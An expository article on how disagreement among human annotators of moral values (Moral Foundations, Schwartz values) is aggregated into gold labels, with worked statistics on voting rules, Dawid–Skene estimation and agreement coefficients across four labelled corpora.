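# Majority and Minority Annotator Labels in the Evaluation of Moral Value Classification

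## How people label moral values in text

Moral value classification is the task of identifying which values, such as fairness or loyalty, a piece of text expresses. Researchers train programs to do this using labels that people supply, then test the programs against labels of the same kind. People often label the same text differently, which matters for both training and testing. For example, when labelling an argument that a multi-party political system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront", one person chose universalism, while another chose achievement and personal security.

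Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, took both labellings from a real dataset and guessed at the reasoning behind each. The reader who chose universalism may have thought that a multi-party system gives everyone equal opportunities. The other may have thought that several parties handle problems better than one, making citizens more secure. The argument mentions neither equality nor safety, so each reader had to supply a step from "fresh ideas" to a value, and they chose different steps.

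Such labels are useful because moral language correlates with things social scientists want to explain. For example, researchers have used labelled tweets to predict violence during the 2015 Baltimore protests and to study charitable giving after Hurricane Sandy. Nobody can read millions of posts, so a research team has people, called annotators, label a few thousand and trains a program, called a classifier, to label the rest. The annotators who label a given text form its panel, which usually has three to six members. In most studies, the researchers then reduce the panel's answers to a single gold label, usually by majority vote, and treat it as correct when they score a classifier.

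### What an annotator has to judge

Annotators label only which value a text expresses, not which value its author holds or whether the text is morally right. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) use the term "value expression" for the extent to which a post conveys the attributes that go with a value.

Labeling a text is separate from identifying its author's values, partly because annotators rarely know who the author is. The coding guide that Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues published with *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* gives the example of someone writing that everything going on with abortion these days is reprehensible. If the writer is a secular liberal, the complaint is probably about women's rights and the value is fairness, but if the writer is a conservative Christian, it is probably about abortion itself and purity fits better. Hoover and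 colleagues therefore train annotators to rely mainly on explicit signals in the text and to infer what an author meant only where the inference is strongly defensible. They also don't want annotators to read purely literally. In another example from the guide, a person announces in capitals an intention to murder a dog because it is just too cute, which no sensible annotator would treat as equivalent to a real wish to see someone killed.

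The labels do not record whether a text is morally right. The sample row in the same guide is a near-quotation from the Sex Pistols' "Anarchy in the U.K.", labeled as subversion of authority. An annotator can choose that label whatever their opinion of anarchy, and it is weak evidence about the person who posted the line, who may just like the song. Similarly, a speech that calls for driving out a minority to protect the nation can express loyalty very strongly, and a classifier that labels it as loyalty is correct.

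Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, point out that annotators draw on their own morals to interpret what they read, because values are abstract and short texts come with little context. Even so, an annotator whose label differs from everyone else's has read the text differently, which does not in itself mean taking a different moral position.

Annotators can also disagree about one value in a text while agreeing about others. Epstein and colleagues showed annotators a post saying that not all disabilities are visible. Every annotator saw concern for equality in it, and none saw tradition. They disagreed about humility. Some saw the post as a strong reminder to be humble when drawing conclusions from people's appearance, while others saw much less humility in it. The post is therefore a split item (a text on which annotators disagree about whether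 a given value is present) for humility only.

### Two lists of values

Annotators need a list of values to choose from, and the datasets discussed here draw on two lists from psychology.

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into five foundations. Care is about kindness and the dislike of other people's pain. Fairness covers justice and rights. Loyalty is about standing by one's group, and authority is about deferring to legitimate leaders and respecting tradition. Purity, which many papers call sanctity, covers the idea that a body or a sacred thing can be defiled. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) gives an easy example of each, such as a post urging people to stand with the troops (loyalty) or one calling marriage sacred and in need of protection from secular corruption (sanctity).

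Each foundation has a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. Hoover and colleagues had annotators label the two poles separately, because a demand to end suffering is not quite the same as a call for compassion. This gave ten labels, plus "non-moral" for texts that express none of them. Falk and Lapesa, like many others, merge the poles again before they train a classifier. Merging affects the apparent amount of disagreement, since two annotators who label the same tweet as care and harm disagree under the ten-label scheme but agree once the poles are merged.

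The other list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" in people's lives. These values cover more than everyday moral concerns, since they include achievement, power and personal security. Schwartz's original 1992 theory had ten basic values, which Epstein and colleagues trace to a questionnaire answered by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. A refined version has 19. Some text datasets use 54 more specific values, such as being polite or being honest.

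Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible motivations and no sharp boundary between them, while values on opposite sides conflict. Annotators who disagree do not always choose neighbouring values. In the multi-party example, universalism belongs to the part of the circle that Schwartz called self-transcendence, and achievement belongs to self-enhancement, which lies directly opposite.

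Under either scheme, a text may express several values or none. A tweet that mentions prayer may express purity, and if the prayer is for somebody's recovery, it may also express care. Hoover and colleagues allow both labels but ask annotators for some restraint, to avoid overcounting values. They also tried asking which value in a text was the main one. Annotators agreed reasonably well about whether a value was present but far less about which was dominant, so the recommended practice is a separate yes or no for each value. Three annotators judging ten values therefore make thirty decisions per tweet, and they can all agree on nine values but disagree on the tenth.

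### Four labelled collections

Most of the evidence about minority labels comes from four datasets, or corpora. Published descriptions of them do not always agree on the counts.

| Corpus | Texts | Annotators in total | Annotations per text | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 35,108 tweets | 13 or 23 | 3 to 8, mostly 3 or 4 | ten virtues and vices, non-moral |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | 16,123 comments (more in later papers) | 5 or 6 | 3 to 5 | six foundations, thin morality, non-moral |
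| News annotations for the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary | 54,867 segments | 654 | about 1.3 on average | five foundations |
| Touché23-ValueEval | about 9,300 arguments | 38 or 39 | 3 or 4 | 54 values, grouped into 20 |

The Twitter corpus covers seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and #MeToo. Moral language is rare even in tweets on these topics, so Hoover and colleagues used a program to estimate how close each tweet came to each virtue and vice. For each topic, they took the 500 top-scoring tweets for each of the ten virtues and vices, and added 500 with scores nearer zero. Because the tweets were not chosen at random, the share of moral tweets in the corpus can't be used to estimate their share on Twitter.

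Its annotators were undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California, and ten of the 13 whom Hoover and colleagues describe placed themselves on the liberal side. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026), which fits a separate set of parameters for every annotator in the released data, works with 23 annotators, as do Falk and Lapesa. For anything computed from the labels, 23 looks like the safer number, although the psychological profiles in the original paper cover only 13 people. Far fewer people labeled each tweet. Roughly six in ten tweets had three annotators, and most of the tweets with five came from the Black Lives Matter set.

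These annotators went through repeated training sessions, and early on they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed a label afterwards. Hoover and colleagues asked them to be consistent, but also encouraged them not to adopt rules of thumb that would raise agreement at the expense of their own judgement. The researchers thought that training that pushes agreement too far hides how subjective the material is. When only one annotator in three marks loyalty on a tweet, that annotator may therefore have made a mistake, or may have used their own judgement as the instructions encouraged.

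The Reddit corpus took a similar approach with a smaller group of annotators. Its creators released it as 16,123 comments from 12 subreddits, the site's topic forums. Falk and Lapesa count 17,457 after removing duplicates, and Skorski and Landowska count 17,885, so comparing scores across papers requires checking which version each one used. There were five trained annotators by one account and six by the other. According to Falk and Lapesa, the final annotators were chosen for reliability and availability, and the instructions again told them to be consistent while relying on their intuition. Unlike the Twitter labels, the Reddit labels split fairness into two foundations, equality and proportionality, and include "thin morality" for comments with a weak moral signal that fits no foundation. Annotators of the Twitter corpus would have had to assign such a comment to a foundation or give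 it no moral label.

The news annotations come from crowd workers, recruited in large numbers, rather than a small coached team. They were used to build the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words with moral associations. Skorski and Landowska report 73,001 annotations from 654 contributors on segments of about 8,000 news documents, from outlets such as CNN, Fox News and The Washington Post. That is about 1.3 annotations for each of the 54,867 segments, so at least two thirds of the segments have only one, and their majority label is a single person's judgement. The data record only the values that annotators marked as present, so, as Skorski and Landowska note, a segment without moral content looks the same as one whose moral content nobody labelled.

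Touché23-ValueEval, the source of the multi-party example, consists of arguments from religious texts, newspaper editorials, online democracy platforms and similar sources. Each argument has a conclusion and a premise for or against it. Homayounirad and colleagues count 9,324 arguments and 39 annotators, all from a Western background; Falk and Lapesa count 9,233 and 38. The instructions were more prescriptive than those for the tweets and comments. Annotators answered yes or no for each of 54 fine-grained values, which the dataset's designers preferred to broad categories because people find it easier to agree on something concrete. The dataset then groups the answers into 20 broader categories. This procedure leaves less room for intuition, which might suggest that a minority label is more likely to be a mistake. The majority may well be mistaken in some cases too, since Falk and Lapesa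 call the procedure cumbersome, and a tired annotator with 54 values to consider can easily miss one that is there.

### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a researcher tests a classifier for loyalty on 100 tweets, 10 of which have the gold label "loyalty present". The classifier marks 12 tweets as expressing loyalty. Of these, the 6 that are among the 10 are true positives, and the other 6 are false positives. The 4 tweets labeled for loyalty that it missed are false negatives, and the 84 that it correctly left unmarked are true negatives.

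Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct, here 6 out of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the gold positives that it found, 6 out of 10, or 0.60. A classifier can push up either figure cheaply. If it marks every tweet its recall is perfect, and if it marks only the one tweet it is surest of, its precision probably is. Researchers therefore usually report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low when either is low:

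F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, would be 90 percent here, since 6 + 84 answers were correct. It is a poor measure for rare values, because a program that never finds loyalty would also get 90 of the 100 tweets right, with a recall of zero. The same problem arises in real data, where Ren and colleagues found that annotators marked purity or degradation in only about 9 percent of the individual annotations in the Twitter corpus. A program that always answered "absent" would therefore match about 91 percent of them. Studies of several values often compute F1 for each and report the plain average, known as macro-F1, in which a rare value such as purity counts as much as a common one.

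All of these formulas treat the gold label as correct. Suppose one of three annotators sees loyalty in a tweet and the other two do not. If the gold label follows the majority, a classifier's prediction of loyalty is scored as a false positive, with the same penalty as if no annotator had seen loyalty in the tweet.

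## How several annotations become one correct answer

Suppose three annotators read a post about a factory owner who accepted the town's subsidies and then moved the jobs abroad. Ana marks fairness and loyalty, Ben marks only fairness, and Carla marks nothing. To score a classifier on this post, a researcher needs a single yes or no for each value, and there are several ways to get one.

Under the majority rule, a value counts as correct for a text only if more than half of its annotators marked it. Fairness has two marks out of three, so it becomes a gold label. Loyalty has one, so it is a minority label, meaning that at least one annotator marked it but a majority did not. Under the any-annotator rule, one mark is enough, and both values become gold labels. A more cautious researcher may score the classifier only on values where the annotators were unanimous. This excludes both fairness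 and loyalty, and the post then serves only as an example of a text without care, authority or purity.

Some research teams ask the annotators to discuss their labels until they agree. Whether they keep loyalty may depend on how good Ana's case is and how firmly she holds to it. Other teams treat the right answer as an unknown fact and estimate its probability from which annotator gave which label. With the error rates used later in this section, that method gives fairness a probability of 0.93 and loyalty 0.41.

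### What voting does to a minority reading

Let p be the share of people who would mark a given value in a given text, and suppose that the annotators are a random sample of those people and work independently. Three annotators produce a majority if exactly two of them mark the value or if all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If 30 percent of people would see loyalty in the post, this comes to 0.216, so loyalty becomes a gold label about one time in five. With five annotators it needs at least three marks, and the probability is

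10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.163

The figure keeps falling towards zero as the panel grows, for any p below one half. Adding annotators improves the dataset in one sense, because the gold label more reliably matches what most people would say. But it also more reliably removes a real minority reading, which in a small panel sometimes becomes the gold label by chance.

The any-annotator rule counts a value if at least one annotator marks it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n annotators. The 30 percent reading is now kept with probability 0.657 in a panel of three and 0.832 in a panel of five. But the rule also keeps mistakes. If each annotator has a 5 percent chance of marking a value by mistake, that value becomes a gold label with probability 0.143 for three annotators and 0.226 for five.

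| Rule | Annotators | Chance of keeping a reading that 30% of people share | Chance of keeping a 5% slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 3 | 0.216 | 0.007 |
| More than half | 4 | 0.084 | 0.0005 |
| At least half | 4 | 0.348 | 0.014 |
| More than half | 5 | 0.163 | 0.001 |
| Any annotator | 3 | 0.657 | 0.143 |
| Any annotator | 4 | 0.760 | 0.185 |
| Any annotator | 5 | 0.832 | 0.226 |

Annotators' slips distort the gold labels most when a value is rare. Suppose that 50 texts out of 1,000 express purity, that each annotator notices it half the time, and that each also marks purity by mistake in 5 percent of the other texts. With three annotators, the any-annotator rule finds about 44 of the 50 but adds about 135 false ones, so about three quarters of its purity labels are wrong. The majority rule adds only about 7 false ones but finds only about 25 of the 50. Which rule is better depends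 on how the labels will be used.

Both rules also only count labels, so they cannot distinguish a careful reading that only one person in twenty would share from a careless mistake that annotators make 5 percent of the time.

### The case for the majority

The formula 3p² − 2p³ also provides the best argument for voting. Suppose each text has one true answer, and let p now be the probability that an annotator gets it right. If each annotator is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4 percent of the time, and a majority of five 83.7 percent. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now known as his jury theorem, in 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and the probability that it is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. A research team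 can therefore improve accuracy by adding annotators of ordinary skill, and anyone can check the majority vote by hand.

The theorem assumes that there is one true answer, which is disputed for value labels. It also assumes independence, meaning that one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. That is doubtful for people who learned the task from the same trainers and coding guide. If all three annotators always make the same mistakes, the panel is right 70 percent of the time, the same as each member alone.

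The remaining condition, that annotators are right more often than wrong, has to hold separately for the texts that express a value, because someone who never marks a rare value is right about most texts but wrong about every text that expresses it. By Skorski and Landowska's estimates, the condition often fails for these texts. In the Reddit corpus, the average annotator missed 52 percent of the comments that expressed loyalty, 55 percent for sanctity and 57 percent for authority. The average annotator also missed more than half for each of care, authority and sanctity in the Twitter corpus, and for each of the five foundations in the news annotations. Marking a value that was absent was much less common, at 4 to 9 percent of the Reddit comments without the value.

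Condorcet's result reverses for values that annotators miss more often than they notice, so a majority vote finds these values less often as the panel grows. On Reddit, the average annotator notices authority in 43.5 percent of the comments that express it. A majority of three such annotators finds it in 40 percent, and a majority of five in 38 percent. Voting also removes almost all false marks, so the gold label for a hard-to-spot value is usually right when it is "present" and often wrong when it is "absent". These figures are rough, since they average over annotators of very different sensitivity and come from a statistical model that assumes there is a true answer. But a larger panel would help only if the annotators' errors were much more evenly split between misses and false marks.

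### Dropping disagreements, or talking them out

If a researcher keeps only unanimous decisions, and each of three annotators marks a value with probability p, a case is kept with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. For a reading that 30 percent of people share, this is 0.37, so 63 percent of such cases drop out of the test. In 93 percent of the cases that remain, all three annotators left the value out, so the minority reading is still usually excluded. The test also becomes easier for the classifier, because the texts that people found hard are gone. In their earlier paper *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) object to a 2025 evaluation by Luana Bulla and others partly because it removed ambiguous texts, which they consider harder.

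Dropping the whole text instead of the single disputed decision can also discard much more material. Suppose that annotators judge ten values, none of which is present, and that each annotator mistakenly marks each value as present 5 percent of the time. If these slips are independent, three annotators agree on any one value 86 percent of the time, but they agree on all ten for only about 21 percent of texts. A rule that discards every text with a disagreement would therefore remove nearly four fifths of the material because of carelessness alone.

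Discussion can correct errors that a vote can't. Carla may have skimmed past the subsidies, and once Ana points to them she may agree that the post is about fairness. But no formula describes the outcome, because Carla may instead give way to a more confident colleague, and the final data would contain the same unanimous yes. Hoover and colleagues used discussion early in their work on the Twitter corpus. Homayounirad and colleagues cite two other value-labelling projects whose annotators settled labels this way (Liscio et al., 2021; Lei et al., 2024). Unless a team saves the labels from before the discussion, nobody can later tell how many unanimous answers began as disagreements, or in which direction the labels changed.

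### Three annotators, three values, no label

Majority voting can leave a post with no gold value even though every annotator found one, but only when annotators choose from a list of values. Suppose that Ana marks only loyalty, Ben only fairness and Carla only care. No value has more than one vote, so the post gets the same gold labels as a text in which nobody found a value. A classifier that predicts loyalty, fairness or care gets a false positive, and only a classifier that finds no value in the post gets a perfect score.

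The chance that three annotators all pick different values depends on how many values fit the text. If k values are equally plausible and each annotator picks one at random, that chance is (1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k), or 22 percent for three plausible values and 48 percent for five. Real annotators do not choose at random, and they may mark several values each, so these figures do not predict the rate in any corpus. But a longer list of values makes such splits more likely, because annotators who broadly agree have more ways to differ on the details.

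The two readers of the multi-party argument in the previous section marked no value in common. If they were the only annotators, a rule that requires more than half of the annotators to mark a value would assign the argument no values, while a rule that requires at least half would assign it all three values they marked.

Grouping values can prevent some of these losses if it happens before the vote. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) introduced the 54 values and 5,270 arguments from which Touché23-ValueEval grew. The researchers settled each fine-grained value first, then counted a broader category as present if any value inside it was. One category, "Universalism: concern", contains having equality, being just and having a world at peace. If three annotators each mark a different one of these, none wins a majority in a vote on the separate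 values, so the category counts as absent even though all three marked something within it. Merging the values first would have made the category unanimous. In the Twitter corpus, merging care with harm before the vote can likewise turn one mark for each into a majority.

### Estimating a hidden true label

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described a method for cases where several doctors record different answers about the same patient. The patient has one true condition, which nobody knows for certain, and the doctors make different kinds of errors at different rates. The method estimates the true conditions and the doctors' error rates together. When applied to value labels, it treats the texts as patients and the annotators as doctors.

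For a single value, the model has two ingredients. One is the prevalence π, the share of texts in which the value is truly present. The other is a confusion matrix for each annotator, a small table of how often that person gives each answer for each true state. With yes-or-no labels, two numbers fill the table: the sensitivity s, which is the probability that the annotator says yes when the value is present, and the false positive rate f, the probability of a yes when it is absent. Given a panel's answers, Bayes' rule then yields the posterior, the probability that the value is present:

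P(present) = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B)

A is the probability of the panel's answers if the value is present. It is the product of s for every annotator who said yes and 1 − s for every annotator who said no. B is the probability of the same answers if the value is absent, calculated the same way with f in place of s.

In the original panel, only Ana marked loyalty. Suppose that all three annotators have a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.05, which is close to the Reddit averages for loyalty. Then

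A = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

B = 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045

With a prevalence of 0.2, the probability that loyalty is present is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.036), or 0.41. With a prevalence of 0.3, it is 0.54. A researcher who rounds at one half would therefore leave loyalty out at the lower prevalence but make it a gold label at the higher one, even though two of the three annotators voted against it.

A single yes can outweigh two noes because the annotators rarely say yes by mistake but often miss a value that is there. Ana's yes is ten times as likely if loyalty is present as if it is absent (0.5 against 0.05), while each no is about half as likely (0.5 against 0.95). Together, the three answers multiply the odds that loyalty is present by about 2.8, which makes "present" the more probable answer if the prevalence exceeds roughly 27 percent. At a prevalence of 5 percent, the probability that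 the value is present is only 0.13.

The result can also depend on which annotator said yes. Suppose that a moral value has a prevalence of 0.1. Ana has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.01, while Ben and Carla each have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 0.02. If only Ana marks the value, the probability that it is present is 0.80. If only Ben marks it, the probability is 0.27. A rule that only counts votes must treat these cases the same way, because each has one yes out of three.

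The method has to estimate these error rates from the labels. It can start by treating the vote shares as provisional answers and calculating how often each annotator departs from them. It then uses those error rates to compute new probabilities for every text, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. However, assuming that every annotator is consistently wrong can fit the data as well as assuming that they are mostly right. Skorski and Landowska therefore add a weak prior in favour of correct answers. It is equivalent to expecting an annotator to be right 80 percent of the time, and it carries no more weight than two or three observations. In the Twitter corpus, with some 5,600 labels per annotator, the data soon outweigh this prior. The news annotations have only about 112 labels per person, and most segments have no second label to compare with the first, so there is much less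 evidence for the error rates.

The method can select a minority label, but only by treating it as probably true and the other annotators as mistaken. If a third of annotators consistently read a request for prayers as purity and the rest consistently do not, the model cannot represent both readings as sound. It treats one group as wrong, usually the smaller one, and raises that group's estimated false positive rates. It also keeps Condorcet's assumption of independence, so two annotators with the same blind spot count as two separate pieces of evidence. In its basic form, it gives each annotator the same error rates on easy and hard texts. Its output of 0.41 is the estimated probability that the loyalty label is correct, assuming that a correct answer exists, while the share of annotators who marked loyalty is 0.33.

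### The rules behind the published labels

Hoover and colleagues call their rule for the Twitter corpus a majority vote, but they also accept exactly half, so purity counts if two of four annotators marked it. Accepting half makes no difference for panels of three or five. With four annotators, it raises the chance that a label that 30 percent of annotators would choose is accepted from 0.084 to 0.348, and makes acceptance more likely than with three annotators.

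Panels with an even number of members produced 6,335 of the corpus's moral labels, and about 61 percent of those were ties. Most of the ties are in the election and #MeToo tweets. In the election set, where nearly nine tweets in ten had four annotators, ties account for roughly 1,800 of the 3,382 moral labels, so a researcher who required more than half would lose over half of that set's gold labels. The Hurricane Sandy tweets all had three annotators, who could not tie, so part of any difference in prevalence between the Sandy and election tweets may come from panel size rather than the tweets themselves. Hoover and colleagues chose the rule because it was familiar and simple, and suggested trying more sensitive methods.

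Later researchers have applied other rules to the same labels. In *The Moral Gap*, Skórski and Landowska use the any-annotator rule for both the Twitter and the Reddit corpus. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, they use a version of the Dawid–Skene model for those two corpora and the news annotations. In *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024) set the threshold for the Reddit corpus at 50 percent. Before applying it, they removed comments with only one annotator and comments whose annotators were unsure, which left 12,864 comments.

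In Bulla and colleagues' version of the Reddit corpus, 72 percent of comments are labelled non-moral, while the error rates in *The Moral Gap* imply that only about 43 percent received no moral value label under the any-annotator rule. The two papers also filtered the comments differently, so the voting rule may not explain the whole difference.

Building a word list from news annotations, like the one in *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, doesn't require a gold label for each passage, but scoring a classifier on those passages requires a rule for choosing one. Many of the passages have a single annotator, and for these the majority rule, the any-annotator rule and unanimity all give the same answer. Only a statistical estimate could overrule that annotator. With the error rates from the worked case and a prevalence of 5 percent, it would overrule a yes, because the probability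 that the yes is correct is only 0.34.

Homayounirad and colleagues list the ValueEval data among those with majority labels. According to the papers that introduced the data, however, Kiesel and colleagues combined the three annotators' answers with MACE, a program that Dirk Hovy and others published in 2013, and ran it separately for each value. MACE is closely related to the Dawid–Skene model. It assumes that an annotator either knows the true answer to an item and reports it, or answers out of habit without regard to the text, and it estimates how often each annotator does each. An annotator who knows the answer 45 percent of the time, and otherwise says yes one time in eleven, has the sensitivity of 0.5 and false positive rate of 0.05 used in the worked case. The original form of MACE also starts with equal odds of yes and no, whereas the Dawid–Skene model uses an estimated prevalence.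 With those error rates and equal odds, one yes and two noes give a probability of 0.73 that the true answer is yes, so the published labels may well include values that only one of the three annotators marked.

The researchers then edited some of the results by hand. In the 2022 data, MACE gave 48 arguments more than ten values, and Kiesel and colleagues cut these down to the five to seven most prevalent. For the larger dataset, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, checked 727 arguments and changed labels where they thought it necessary. These were the arguments for which MACE's result was close to an even split, plus all those from two sources that had confused some annotators, an Islamic religious text and *The New York Times*. The gold label for a difficult argument may therefore be the judgement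 of a researcher who was not on the annotation panel.

Very few arguments lost all their values in this process. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues count 18 out of 9,324, and 94 percent have at least two values. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023), the report on the public competition that used the data, puts the share without a value at 2 percent for the religious text and 15 percent for the newspaper, which accounts for all 18. The 39 teams tried to match labels that came from a statistical model and some manual correction, on 20 categories that nobody had annotated directly. To measure a classifier against a true majority of the ValueEval annotators, a researcher has to recount the individual answers.

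## What agreement statistics show about value labels

A paper that introduces a labelled dataset usually reports annotator agreement as one number for each value, and readers use that number to judge how much to trust the gold labels. For moral values, the number depends heavily on the formula. Hoover and colleagues report agreement about fairness in their hate-speech tweets as 0.03 under one formula and 0.94 under another, using the same annotations.

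### The coefficients

Suppose two annotators label 100 texts for purity. Both mark it in 2 texts, neither marks it in 90, and each marks it in 4 texts where the other does not. Raw agreement, the share of texts on which they gave the same answer, is 0.92. This overstates how well they agree about purity, because each marks only 6 texts in 100, and two people who marked that few at random would still agree on most texts.

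In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, kappa, that subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if both annotators kept their own rates of yes and no but assigned their answers to the texts at random. Here Pe is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, so kappa is 0.033 / 0.113, or 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

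Cohen's formula works for two annotators. Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to larger panels in 1971. His method averages the share of agreeing pairs in each panel over the texts and computes chance agreement from the overall share of yes answers. Whether one or two of three annotators mark a value, only one of the three pairs agrees, so a minority label and a two-to-one majority lower Fleiss' kappa by the same amount.

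Fleiss' kappa also needs the same number of annotators for every text, which the Twitter corpus doesn't have. Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from content analysis, allows for missing annotations:

α = 1 − Do / De

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement between pairs of labels on the same text and De is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled across the texts. Alpha uses whatever pairs exist, so a text with a single label drops out. Ren and colleagues chose alpha for the Twitter corpus because many labels are missing, as each annotator labelled only about a seventh of the tweets on average. Alpha is 0.29 for the two purity annotators.

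The remaining coefficient in wide use is PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. It keeps Cohen's formula but fixes chance agreement at one half, as if annotators who guessed would toss a coin:

PABAK = (Po − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2Po − 1

For the purity annotators this gives 0.84. With k possible answers instead of two, the formula becomes (kPo − 1) / (k − 1), which is algebraically the same as a much older coefficient, S. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, traces S to 1954 and describes it as assuming that all categories are equally likely. The name PABAK is a little misleading because the formula has no term for prevalence and only puts raw agreement on a different scale.

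Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which sets chance agreement for a yes-or-no label at 2q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of yes answers. Chance agreement is therefore small for rare labels, and the purity annotators have an AC1 of 0.91.

### What rarity does to the numbers

Suppose the same two annotators label a common value. They still disagree on 8 texts, but both mark the value in 46 and neither marks it in the other 46.

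| | Rare value | Common value |
|---|---|---|
| Both marked it | 2 | 46 |
| Neither marked it | 90 | 46 |
| Only one marked it | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| F1 of one annotator against the other | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Marked texts that rest on a single vote | 8 of 10 | 8 of 54 |

Raw agreement and PABAK are identical in the two cases. But when one annotator marks the common value in a text, the other also marks it 92 percent of the time, compared with only a third of the time for the rare value. This rate measures how likely a second annotator is to confirm a "purity present" label, and kappa is a much better guide to it than raw agreement or PABAK.

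The minimum possible PABAK also rises as a value gets rarer. If annotators mark a value in a share q of their labels, two of them can disagree on at most a share 2q of the texts, so PABAK cannot fall below 1 − 4q. A value marked in 2 percent of labels therefore has a PABAK of at least 0.92, even if no two annotators ever mark it in the same text.

Kappa can drop even when raw agreement is high, because it measures how well annotators agree about which texts are the exceptions, and two raters can approve nearly everything without agreeing on that. Many researchers regard the drop as a defect, and Feinstein and Cicchetti described it as a paradox in 1990. It seems paradoxical partly because people expect high raw agreement to give a high kappa. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, has an extreme example. Its two raters each approved 95 percent of the items and agreed on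 90.4 percent, but chance alone predicts 90.5 percent, so kappa is −0.011 while PABAK is 0.808. The paper reports both and does not claim high agreement beyond chance, which seems right.

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) encountered the same problem with values in *Value Kaleidoscope*. They built a model that lists the values, rights and duties bearing on an everyday situation, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, and had three annotators judge whether each of 698 items was relevant. Pairs of annotators agreed 90.3 percent of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.073. These figures imply that about 94 percent of the answers were the same, presumably "relevant", and that when one annotator gave the rare answer, another also gave it about one time in eight, compared with one in eighteen by chance. When the annotators judged whether the model was right that a value supports or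 opposes an action, raw agreement was lower, at 86.0 percent, but kappa was much higher, at 0.345, so which task shows better agreement depends on the statistic used.

### Agreement in the moral foundations corpora

Skorski and Landowska report PABAK for three of the corpora. The table shows their figures next to the share of individual Twitter annotations that mark each foundation, based on counts by Ren and colleagues.

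| Foundation | Share of Twitter annotations | PABAK, Twitter | PABAK, Reddit | PABAK, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20.4% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 19.2% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Loyalty | 13.6% | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 14.4% | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Sanctity (purity) | 9.3% | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Any foundation | n/a | 0.34 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Sanctity on Reddit appears to have the highest agreement of any value in the three corpora, with a PABAK of 0.83, which corresponds to 91.5 percent agreement. But Skorski and Landowska estimate that the average Reddit annotator notices sanctity in only 44.6 percent of the comments that express it. Two such annotators, working independently, would agree on about 51 percent of those comments (0.446² + 0.554²), roughly the rate expected from coin flips. They would agree on 93 percent of the comments without sanctity. Overall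 agreement is close to 93 percent, as expected if few comments express sanctity and nearly all the agreement is about its absence.

The same estimates cast doubt on the whole Reddit ranking. Care and fairness have the lowest PABAK of the five foundations on Reddit, but annotators missed them least often. They missed care in 42 percent of the comments that expressed it and fairness in 41 percent, compared with more than half for each of the other three.

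On Twitter the order is nearly the reverse, with care first and authority last, so rarity can't be the only influence on PABAK. Ren and colleagues found low to moderate alphas on the same tweets, and the alphas were noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. The same three foundations rank lowest on both a coefficient that allows for prevalence and one that ignores it, so the disagreement about them is probably real.

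The published PABAK for sanctity on Twitter is 0.58. It should be at least about 0.63 if averaged over pairs of annotators, because purity or degradation appears in 9.3 percent of annotations. The lower figure would make sense if Skorski and Landowska counted a tweet as agreed only when its whole panel was unanimous. In panels of three, that stricter count lowers a pairwise PABAK of 0.72 to 0.58. PABAKs from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same labels.

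The news column needs even more caution. The data record only positive marks, so every annotator who appears in them marked at least one foundation, and the perfect score for "any foundation" is an artefact of this. At least two thirds of the segments have only one annotation, so the news figures describe agreement on at most the remaining third.

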